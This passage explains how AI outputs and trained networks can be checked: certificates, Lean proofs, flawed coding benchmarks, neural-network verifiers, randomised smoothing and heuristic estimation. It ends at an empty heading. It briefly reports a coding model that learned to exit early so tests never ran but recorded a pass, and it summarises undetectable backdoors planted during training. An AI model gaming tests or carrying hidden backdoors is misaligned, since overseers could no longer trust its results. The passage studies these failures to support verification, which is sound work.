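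Such proofs can be enormous. In 2016, Heule, Kullmann and Marek used a SAT solver to show that however the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 are coloured red or blue, some *a*, *b* and *c* of the same colour satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². The proof took up 200 terabytes. A single colouring with no such triple is enough to prove that the numbers up to 7,824 can avoid one. Checking a proof that no assignment works can take about as long as finding it, but the checker is far simpler than the solver, and researchers have formally verified several checkers.

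### Program checking

In 1989, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this idea into a general theory in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*. Their checker receives a program and one input, and it may run the program on other inputs. With high probability, it must accept if the program is right on every input and report a fault if the program is wrong on the given input. If the program is right on the given input but wrong on others, the checker may give either verdict.

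Blum and Kannan also required the checker to be faster than any known program for the problem, not counting the time spent running the program being checked. This stops a programmer from using a second solver as the checker, because it might make the same mistakes as the first.

One of their examples is a program that decides whether two graphs, meaning sets of points joined by lines, are the same except for the labels on the points. If the program answers "same", the checker runs it on modified copies of the graphs to match up the points one at a time, then confirms the matching line by line. If the program answers "different", there is no matching to check, so the checker picks one of the graphs at random, shuffles its labels and runs the program on the result and the first graph. A correct program's answer always shows which graph the checker picked if the two really are different. If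 they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no information about the choice, so the program is right only half the time. After 20 rounds, the probability that a wrong "different" goes undetected is about one in a million.

### Neural networks that write formal proofs

The same reasoning applies when the heuristic is a neural network. Distribution shift and adversarial inputs can make the network fail more often, but they can't make a sound checker accept a wrong answer.

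Mathematics suits this arrangement because proof checkers already exist. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its small core program checks every step. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* describes an early network that wrote proofs for Lean. One problem was to prove that *x* − *p* = 2 − 2*p*, where *x* is below 2 and *p* is the absolute value of *x* − 2. The network replaced the absolute value with −(*x* − 2), and a standard procedure for linear equations finished the proof. Each new proof that Lean accepted became training data. The network eventually solved 41.2% of a collection of olympiad-style problems, up from a previous record of 29.3%. Each failure only left a problem without a proof, so a failure rate that would be unacceptable in most software was tolerable here.

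Without such a check, experts have to read the proofs. In February 2026, OpenAI published its model's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI considered at least five attempts likely to be correct after expert feedback, but experts had found an error in an attempt it had been confident about.

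On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), which also gives the error as the reason for the withdrawal. OpenAI also revised 14 others. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi notes that the withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs.

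The model attempted about 4,000 problems, so even a fairly careful reviewer can let through many wrong proofs. Suppose 300 attempts succeed and 3,700 fail, and the reviewer mistakes 3% of the failed ones for correct proofs. The reviewer then accepts 111 wrong proofs along with the 300 correct ones, and 27% of the published results are wrong.

Checking the rest by hand will be slow. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only one with a formal proof (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026).

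### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what the mathematicians intended.

For example, the twin prime conjecture claims that beyond any number *N* there are two different primes, *p* and *q*, at most 2 apart. Someone might write "at most 2 apart" in Lean as *q* − *p* ≤ 2, with *p* and *q* as natural numbers. But subtraction on natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 97 − 101 equals 0. Any two different primes beyond *N* then satisfy the condition if *q* is the smaller one. A short proof of this statement would pass the check without proving the conjecture.

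This matters more when the network also writes the formal statement. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, a system that translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then proves it, while a separate checker verifies each step. The checker can't detect a mistranslation. A reader also has to check that the proof adds no unproved assumptions. Fortunately, a statement is usually much shorter than its proof, although it may rely on long chains of definitions.

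A mismatch can also arise between a formal proof and the paper published with it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the formal proof, written in Lean, does not match the one in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem holds, but the Lean check is not evidence that the paper's argument is right.

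### Self-proving models

Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum proposed in 2024 that a network could learn to justify its own answers to a checker. They call such a network a self-proving model. Their main experiment used the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers.

The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and the certificate is the pair −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The checker confirms this sum and that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the sum, so no common divisor is larger than 6. If the network's output were 3, no certificate could work, because any sum of integer multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

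A small transformer trained only to output greatest common divisors was right almost every time but gave no proof of its answers. After training on examples of accepted proofs, it produced a proof that the checker accepted for about 60% of inputs. Further training that rewarded accepted proofs raised this to 78%, and training on examples that included the intermediate steps of the calculation reached 96%. The 96% is an average over inputs from one source and could fall if the distribution of inputs changed. The checker is guaranteed to reject every wrong answer, whatever the input or network. A way to check greatest common divisors has been known since antiquity, but extending the method to another task requires a checker for that task.

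### Software tests as faulty checkers

Most programs have no full specification, so developers check code by running tests. A test suite can reject correct code or accept faulty code. OpenAI found both problems when it audited two popular benchmarks for coding models.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks taken from real bug reports. A model gets the report and the old code, and it solves the task if its change passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. OpenAI had picked tasks that o3 struggled with, so this percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the flawed tasks they found make up 16% of it.

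In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the bug report, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another, the task describes one bug, but the tests check three because the original programmer fixed all three at once. A model may still pass tests like these if its training data included the original repair. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning referred to release notes that included a parameter missing from the task description.

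OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline with human supervision flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, while human engineers flagged 249. The two reviews differed most over tests that covered too little of the requested feature, which let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers identified this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the pipeline.

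The best pass rate on these tasks had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. The pipeline classified 531 tasks as sound, so that model must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories. The copied code passed the tests and may well have worked, but passing didn't show whether the model could write it.

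A checker that accepts some wrong answers becomes less reliable when a search uses it to choose an answer. Suppose one candidate program in 10,000 is correct, and one in 1,000 is wrong but passes the tests. A search that generates candidates until one passes will return a wrong program ten times out of eleven. Training against the tests can make this worse, because it rewards any program that passes, including wrong ones, and so makes them more common. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a coding model that learned during training to end the program early, so that the tests never ran but the system recorded a pass.

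### Tasks without a cheap checker

Some precisely defined problems have no known short certificate. For example, the claim that White can force a win from a complicated chess position has an exact meaning, but the natural certificate is a plan with a reply to every possible defence, and that plan may be far too large to write down.

Advice and long-term planning are harder still to check, because they also lack a specification. If an assistant recommends a retirement plan, a program can check that the plan's arithmetic is right and that it obeys tax law. Whether the plan was wise depends on decades of events and on how the alternatives would have turned out, and nobody will observe those alternatives. A person or a second network can rate the advice immediately, but the rating depends on how good the advice looks today, so training on such ratings also rewards advice that looks better than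 it is.

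## Proving properties of a trained network

Few tasks have a quick way to check single answers, but some useful properties of a network are easy to state precisely. For these it may be possible to prove claim 5, that the property holds for every input in a stated set. After training, the weights are fixed numbers and the network is an ordinary formula. A proof about that formula doesn't depend on how the engineers found the weights, so it is valid even though training is a heuristic. Formal verification means finding such proofs, usually with a program called a verifier. If the engineers retrain the network, even slightly, they need a new proof.

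### A network with two units

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output of the network *y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁) never exceeds 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1.

Interval propagation computes the range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output has the same range, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. That bound is correct but too loose to settle the question. In fact, *y* cannot reach 2, because both units would have to output 1 at once, which would require each input to be larger than the other. Interval propagation does not rule this case out because it keeps a separate range for each unit and no record of how the units are related.

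Splitting the inputs into two cases solves the problem. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, the second unit outputs 0 and *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If *x*₂ is larger, the first unit outputs 0 and *y* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

A program can also split the input region without using any information about the network. If it cuts each input range in half, it gets four squares, and interval propagation gives a limit of 1 on each.

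Linear bound propagation avoids the split here by writing its bounds as linear functions of the inputs. When *z* is between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2. So *y* is at most (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2, which equals 1 because the inputs cancel.

| Method | Cases | Proved limit on *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 1 | 2 |
| Interval propagation, each input range halved | 4 | 1 |
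| Split on which input is larger | 2 | 1 |
| Linear bound propagation | 1 | 1 |

The straight line touches the ReLU's graph only at the two ends of the range. In a deep network, the gaps between the line and the graph add up from layer to layer, so the verifier usually has to split the problem into smaller cases as well.

### Branch and bound

A branch-and-bound verifier computes a bound over the whole input set. It stops if the bound proves the property or if it finds an input that violates the property, which it reports as a counterexample. Otherwise it splits the set in two and does the same with each part.

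For a ReLU network, a split can fix whether one unit is active (its sum is positive) or inactive (its output is zero). Once every unit is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear programming solver can check the property for that combination. In principle, the method therefore always reaches an answer, but *n* units have 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

If a verifier splits the input ranges instead, the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph gives more than 10⁹²⁴. Verifiers therefore tend to split inputs when a network has only a few inputs, and units when it has many inputs. Either way, they depend on good bounds to settle most cases without further splitting.

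No method is likely to avoid the explosion on every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. Their proof turns a SAT formula into a network. For the clause "*a* or *b* or not *c*", with 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − (*a* + *b* + 1 − *c*)).

The value for each clause is 1 if any part of the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The values for *n* clauses add up to *n* only if the assignment makes all of them true, so determining whether the output can reach *n* is the same as solving the formula. Further units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. As with other hardness theorems, this leaves open how hard it is to verify the networks people want to verify.

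### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 neural networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

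Engineers had tested the earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which left gaps between the tested points. Earlier dedicated verifiers had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units.

Reluplex extends the simplex method by letting a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent while it searches for a network input that violates the property, and then correcting them. It splits on a unit, considering the active and inactive cases separately, only after correcting that unit five times. After splitting on about 10% of the units, it could often determine whether each of the others was active.

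The researchers checked ten properties. They proved that 42 networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Another property limits the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks, taking an average of 2.7 hours each, and ran out of time on the other four. A third check found an input for which a network's output differed from the lookup table's, and the researchers planned to correct this by retraining.

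A specification can be wrong even for a narrow task. In one case, the researchers required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring instruction when the other aircraft is far away and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. The researchers then decided this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous instruction.

They also checked local robustness, meaning that the network gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a chosen one. For one of the inputs they tried, the proof took 6 seconds at a distance of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. Robustness is a weaker property than correctness, because a network that answers "cat" to every input is perfectly robust.

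### The 2026 verification competition

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 tasks in the main track, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 tasks (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Like the other leading tools, it runs a branch-and-bound search that uses linear bound propagation on graphics chips.

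Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within a limit of about two minutes per task, and the winner took about two seconds on many of them. The table gives the winner's results on some of the tasks.

| Network | Weights | Property | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | the ten properties from 2017 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | same class throughout a box around known paraphrases | 1,080 of 1,080 |
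| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | same class after changes to between one and all of the pixels | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | same class after small changes to the image | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | same class if no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 | 123 of 200 |

The number of weights is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The rates also depend on how the proposers chose the tasks. For the transformers and the CIFAR-100 networks, they removed images that a basic method could already verify.

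The sentence classifiers come closest to language, but only a small part of the system is verified. A language model first turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier works on 30 numbers per sentence. One classifier recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The proposers generated paraphrases of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contained all of them. Such a box can include points that no real sentence produces and leave out paraphrases that the proposers did not generate. The winner found a counterexample in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but some of these counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence.

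Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes the network less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen contributed networks trained in this way to the competition. One of them classifies 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN can also prove that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel value alters the correct answer. For a different network, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. Each proof covers only small changes to one test image, so the share of new photographs with the same protection has to be estimated from the test set, just as ordinary accuracy is.

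### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is a program and can be wrong. The organisers recorded incorrect results for eight of the 13 tools, ranging from one for the winner to 955 for a new tool with a last-minute bug. These counts include cases where the counterexample was missing or failed when the organisers ran the network on it. A false claim that a property holds is more dangerous, because a user may act on it, and is harder to catch.

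The competition can normally refute a claim that a property holds only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that the property holds in all 200 tasks, 77 more than the winner could prove. This may be a real advance, but a program that always answered "holds" would probably have scored as well, because the proposers had removed most images with known counterexamples. ACT also received ten penalties on other tasks. Another entrant, SobolBox, does not claim to prove anything. It searches for violations and may report that a property holds if it finds none. The competition credited it with 204 such answers and penalised it twice.

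Two sets of tasks test verifiers more directly. One consists of SAT formulas with known answers, translated into networks. The other contains counterexamples hidden where standard search methods are unlikely to find them. The winner made its only recorded error on these tasks. The second-place tool, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although two researchers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

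Rounding is another weakness. Many verifiers reason about exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers, so an output proven never to exceed 1 might come out as 1.0000001. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers stopped accepting inputs outside the limits, but they acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

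The best remedy is for verifiers to output checkable proofs, as SAT solvers do. Researchers have built early versions, and Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing only has to run the network, without following its formula through every layer as branch and bound does, so it also works on networks too large or complicated for other verifiers. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard guarantee for randomised smoothing in 2019.

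The method replaces the network with a smoothed classifier, which adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class that the network chooses most often. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and *p* the probability that the network chooses the top class. If *p* is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every input within a distance of

σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*).

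Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability *p*. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.326, so the certified radius is about 1.16.

To see why, suppose an adversary shifts the input. Among all networks with *p* = 0.99, the one most vulnerable to this shift assigns the top class to every point on one side of a flat boundary and another class to every point on the far side. Only 1% of the noise crosses the boundary, so the boundary must be 2.326 standard deviations away, or 1.16. After any smaller shift, the centre of the noise is still on the near side, and the top class keeps more than half of the probability.

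The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a photograph with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, a radius of 1.16 allows every value to change by 0.021. That radius does not cover ordinary changes such as darkening every value by 0.1, which moves the image a distance of 5.5.

Nobody knows *p* exactly, so the certificate is statistical. An engineer can use a few noisy copies to pick the likely top class and then draw 688 new ones. If *p* were below 0.99, the chance that all 688 gave that class would be less than 0.1%. If all 688 do, the engineer can certify the radius of 1.16 with 99.9% confidence. Even if 100,000 copies all gave that class, the radius would rise only to about 1.9.

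The certificate guarantees only that the smoothed classifier's answer is stable around one input, and that answer can still be wrong. It doesn't apply to the original network, so a company that certified the smoothed classifier but deployed the network without the noise would have no guarantee. Stronger noise gives a larger radius for the same *p*, but it makes images harder to recognise.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

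In the two-unit network, noticing that the units are never active together led to a short, exact proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) investigated whether understanding how a trained transformer works can lead to such proofs too. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights how it computes its answers.

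"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" attempts to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 very small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list. The simplest proof is to run the network on every list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ lists, or about 17 million. This proof gives the exact accuracy, but its length grows exponentially with the length of the list.

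A shorter proof can use the networks' mechanism, which gives the most attention to the largest number and then copies that number to the output. The proof can check the attention for each pair of numbers, of which there are only 4,096, and the copying for each number separately. But it must assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out, so the accuracy it proves is lower than the true accuracy.

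Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter limits. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a way to grade explanations, and counts an explanation as good if a program can turn it into a short, tight proof.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small terms, each between −0.01 and 0.01, with no visible pattern. In practice the terms mostly cancel, leaving a total of perhaps 0.1 or less. A worst-case proof has to allow for a total of 1, which may be enough to change the answer. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic estimates of typical behaviour, which lack the certainty of a proof.

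In 2024, Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and ran about three times faster than checking all 14,400 pairs, which is a modest saving on a tiny problem. Gross and colleagues studied transformers with a single attention layer and none of the other layers that language models contain, so the method is still far from practical use on large networks.

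### Guaranteed safe AI

The properties so far concern a network's outputs, but people usually care about the effects of those outputs. A proof about effects also needs a description of the world.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of approaches that share three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's environment behaves, a safety specification states which property the system should satisfy, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, a limit on a probability, or a comparable assurance.

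The dosing network has a verified limit of 40 mg. The specification might be that a patient's blood pressure never falls by more than 25 units, and the world model might include the assumption that each milligram lowers it by at most 0.5 units. The verifier then only has to multiply the two limits, since 40 × 0.5 = 20, which is less than 25. If some patients respond by 0.7 units per milligram, the world model is wrong and their pressure can fall by 28 units, so a patient can be harmed even though the proof is still correct.

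The verification competition already includes small problems with all three parts. In one set of tasks, a neural network controls a drone that moves in two dimensions, the specification is a stability property, and the world model is a small network trained to imitate the drone's motion. The whole combination has only 275 weights. The winner solved all 80 tasks, but its proofs apply to a real drone only if the world model is accurate enough.

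For more capable systems, the work still consists mainly of plans and components. In 2024, the British research agency ARIA started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop the approach. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" as a priority but describes world models with formal guarantees as challenging to construct. It also suggests extracting parts of what a network has learned as formally verified code, which would suit rocket steering better than face recognition. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn world models that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier results in which researchers could measure a learned model's error, but the overall system is a vision for future research.

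Critics doubt that anyone can make the world model and the specification adequate. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, and that the most worrying threats involve systems too complex to model, such as human bodies and societies. Learning the model from data doesn't remove this difficulty. Yu (2026) surveyed 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concluded that predictive accuracy alone can't establish that a world model is safe, because errors in observation, memory or prediction can lead to unsafe decisions. A system that searches for plans its model rates as safe may also favor situations where the model is wrong.

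Dalrymple and colleagues answer part of this in advance by saying that the world model need not be complete, and that how much detail it needs depends on the specification and the context of use. A dosing system, for example, does not need to model the weather. They also recommend erring on the side of caution where feasible, either by letting the model include more outcomes than will really occur or by using several models. Monitoring is another partial answer. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* proposes that systems detect and correct deviations from their specifications as they operate, although some harms happen too quickly for this.

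A cautious model can also make the proof impossible. If the dosing model allowed for a fall of up to 1 unit per milligram, the 40 mg limit would guarantee only that the pressure falls by at most 40 units, and the verifier would reject a network that may be safe. The replies are convincing for tasks with well-understood physics and a short list of harms, such as flying a small drone. They are much weaker for a general assistant that talks to millions of people, because nobody can yet specify what it should do or set useful bounds on how people will respond.

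### Backdoors that efficient tests cannot find

A buyer may also want proof that nobody has tampered with a network. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants during training, so that a secret change to an input produces an answer of their choice.

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in a network. No efficient test that only runs the network on chosen inputs can distinguish it from an honestly trained one. For certain training methods, the backdoor is undetectable even if the tester can examine all the weights and the training data.

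The result also limits verification. The researchers constructed a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, although every input can be changed slightly to alter its answer. An efficient verifier that certified the robust classifier would also have to certify this one, because otherwise the verifier would itself be a test that distinguishes them, but the second certificate would be false. A verifier that never issues a false certificate must therefore either certify neither classifier or take an impractical amount of time.

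The theorem means that a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier can't always rely on inspecting the finished network, and may need control over the training itself. It does not imply that ordinary training creates such backdoors, and it doesn't undermine the proofs about ACAS Xu, which are valid whoever trained the networks. In 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that for some kinds of task, a user can neutralise a backdoor without detecting whether the network had one.

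## Estimating behaviour from the weights without a proof

Proofs about large networks tend to fail because they must allow for every way small unexplained effects could add up. Number theorists face the same difficulty with prime numbers, yet they often make accurate estimates without a proof.

### Counting twin primes

A twin-prime pair is two primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs. But by the prime number theorem, a number near *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*, which is about 1/13.8 when *N* is a million. If *n* being prime were independent of *n* + 2 being prime, both would be prime for about one *n* in 13.8², which gives about 5,240 pairs below a million.

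The true count is 8,169, and two corrections explain nearly all of the difference. First, primes are more common among smaller numbers, so adding up 1/(ln *n*)² over the whole range, instead of using its value at a million throughout, raises the estimate to about 6,250.

The second correction is for dependence. If *n* is an odd prime, *n* + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. But a prime above 3 leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, *n* + 2 is a multiple of 3. So *n* + 2 is not divisible by 3 only half the time, compared with two-thirds of the time for an ordinary number, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, and the factors for larger primes are closer to 1. Together, all these factors raise the estimate by 32%, to about 8,250, which is within 1% of the count.

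The same method can also fail completely. It predicts 5,240 pairs of primes below a million that differ by 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) calls the first step in this reasoning the presumption of independence. If nobody knows of a relationship between two quantities *X* and *Y*, the default estimate for the average of *XY* is the average of *X* times the average of *Y*. Anyone who later finds a relationship can revise the estimate. A heuristic argument is reasoning that relies on this presumption and is otherwise deductive.

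A heuristic argument is usually much easier to find than a proof, which must rule out every dependence the argument leaves out. Unlike sampling, which extrapolates from observed cases, a heuristic argument gives a reason for its answer.

The estimate is uncertain partly because of chance. The method predicts about one twin-prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none or three would not be surprising. Somebody may also have overlooked a dependence, and the calculated probabilities do not include this risk. For example, if the method ignores the fact that one of any two consecutive integers is even, it gives a probability of 1 to the false claim that infinitely many such pairs are both prime.

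Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously because, without formal rules, they can't exclude bias in their judgment of which arguments are convincing.

### Six properties of a good estimator

Formal rules would allow a computer to check a heuristic argument, as Lean checks a proof. Christiano and colleagues want a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. They list six properties that it should have:

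- The estimate for a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate for a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the estimates.
- If someone can prove that a quantity is at least zero, a corresponding argument keeps its estimate at or above zero.
- Irrelevant arguments leave the estimate unchanged.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments also leaves it unchanged.
- The estimate for a product is the product of the estimates, unless an argument gives a reason to think the factors are related.

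Simple candidates fail this list. One such candidate always takes the midpoint between the best proved limits. Suppose *A* and *B* are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove more about them. The midpoint rule gives each of the four possible combinations a probability of 1/2. These probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination must occur. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

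They left out a seventh property, that a valid argument should always improve the estimate, because even an ideal estimator would lack it. Suppose *A*, *B* and *C* are each 1 or −1, so the default estimate for their sum is 0. A proof that *A* = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If *B* and *C* are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has doubled the error. Someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find some, so a supplier could make a network look safer by presenting only the arguments that lower its estimated failure rate.

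### Cumulants and impossible probabilities

Christiano and colleagues suggest a test case: estimating how often a Boolean circuit outputs 1 when its input bits are random. In their example, two AND gates share an input and feed a final gate that outputs 1 if exactly one of them does. Each AND gate has a 1/4 chance of outputting 1, so treating them as independent gives an estimate of 2 × 1/4 × 3/4, or 0.375, for the final gate. The true value is 0.25, because the shared input makes the two AND gates agree more often.

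A better estimate has to keep track of some dependence. The covariance of *X* and *Y* is the average of *XY* minus the product of their averages, so the presumption of independence sets an unknown covariance to zero. Cumulants extend covariance to larger groups of quantities. The first cumulant of a single quantity is its average, and the second is its variance. For two quantities, the second-order cumulant is their covariance. A third-order cumulant measures dependence among three quantities that their averages and covariances do not account for, and so on. For a Gaussian distribution, every cumulant above the second order is zero.

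Cumulant propagation, the best general proposal in the 2022 paper, works through a calculation step by step, tracks a chosen set of cumulants and treats the rest as zero. Unfortunately, it often produces impossible probabilities. For example, suppose three events each have probability 0.3 and no two ever happen together. Each covariance is then 0 − 0.3², or −0.09. With the third-order cumulant set to zero, the estimated probability that all three happen is

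0.3³ + 3 × 0.3 × (−0.09) = −0.054.

The true probability is zero. The pairwise facts are correct, but setting the remaining cumulant to zero contradicts them.

### Estimating the two-unit network

A short proof gave a limit of 1 for the network *y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). The same network illustrates how cumulant propagation works on weights. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, their difference has average 0 and variance 1/6, so its standard deviation is about 0.408.

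The simplest approach treats the difference as Gaussian. The average of a ReLU applied to a Gaussian with average 0 is its standard deviation divided by √(2π), which is 0.163 here. The two units together give an estimate of 0.326 for the average of *y*, and the true average is 0.333.

Each unit has an estimated variance of 0.057, so if the units were independent, *y* would have a variance of 0.114. But the two units are never active together, so their product is always zero and their covariance is −0.163², or −0.027. The variance of a sum includes the covariance twice, which reduces the estimate to 0.061. The true variance is 0.056.

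The remaining error comes from assuming that the difference is Gaussian. Its distribution is actually triangular, with a third cumulant of zero and a fourth of −1/60. Including the fourth cumulant raises the estimated average by 2.5%.

| Information used | Average of *y* | Variance of *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian difference, independent units | 0.326 | 0.114 |
| Also, the units are never active together | 0.326 | 0.061 |
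| Also, the fourth cumulant of the difference | 0.334 | 0.055 |
| True values | 0.333 | 0.056 |

Each added fact improved these estimates, but none of the first three rows includes an error bound. Without the last row, a reader could not tell that 0.114 is twice the true value.

### Rare outputs of language models

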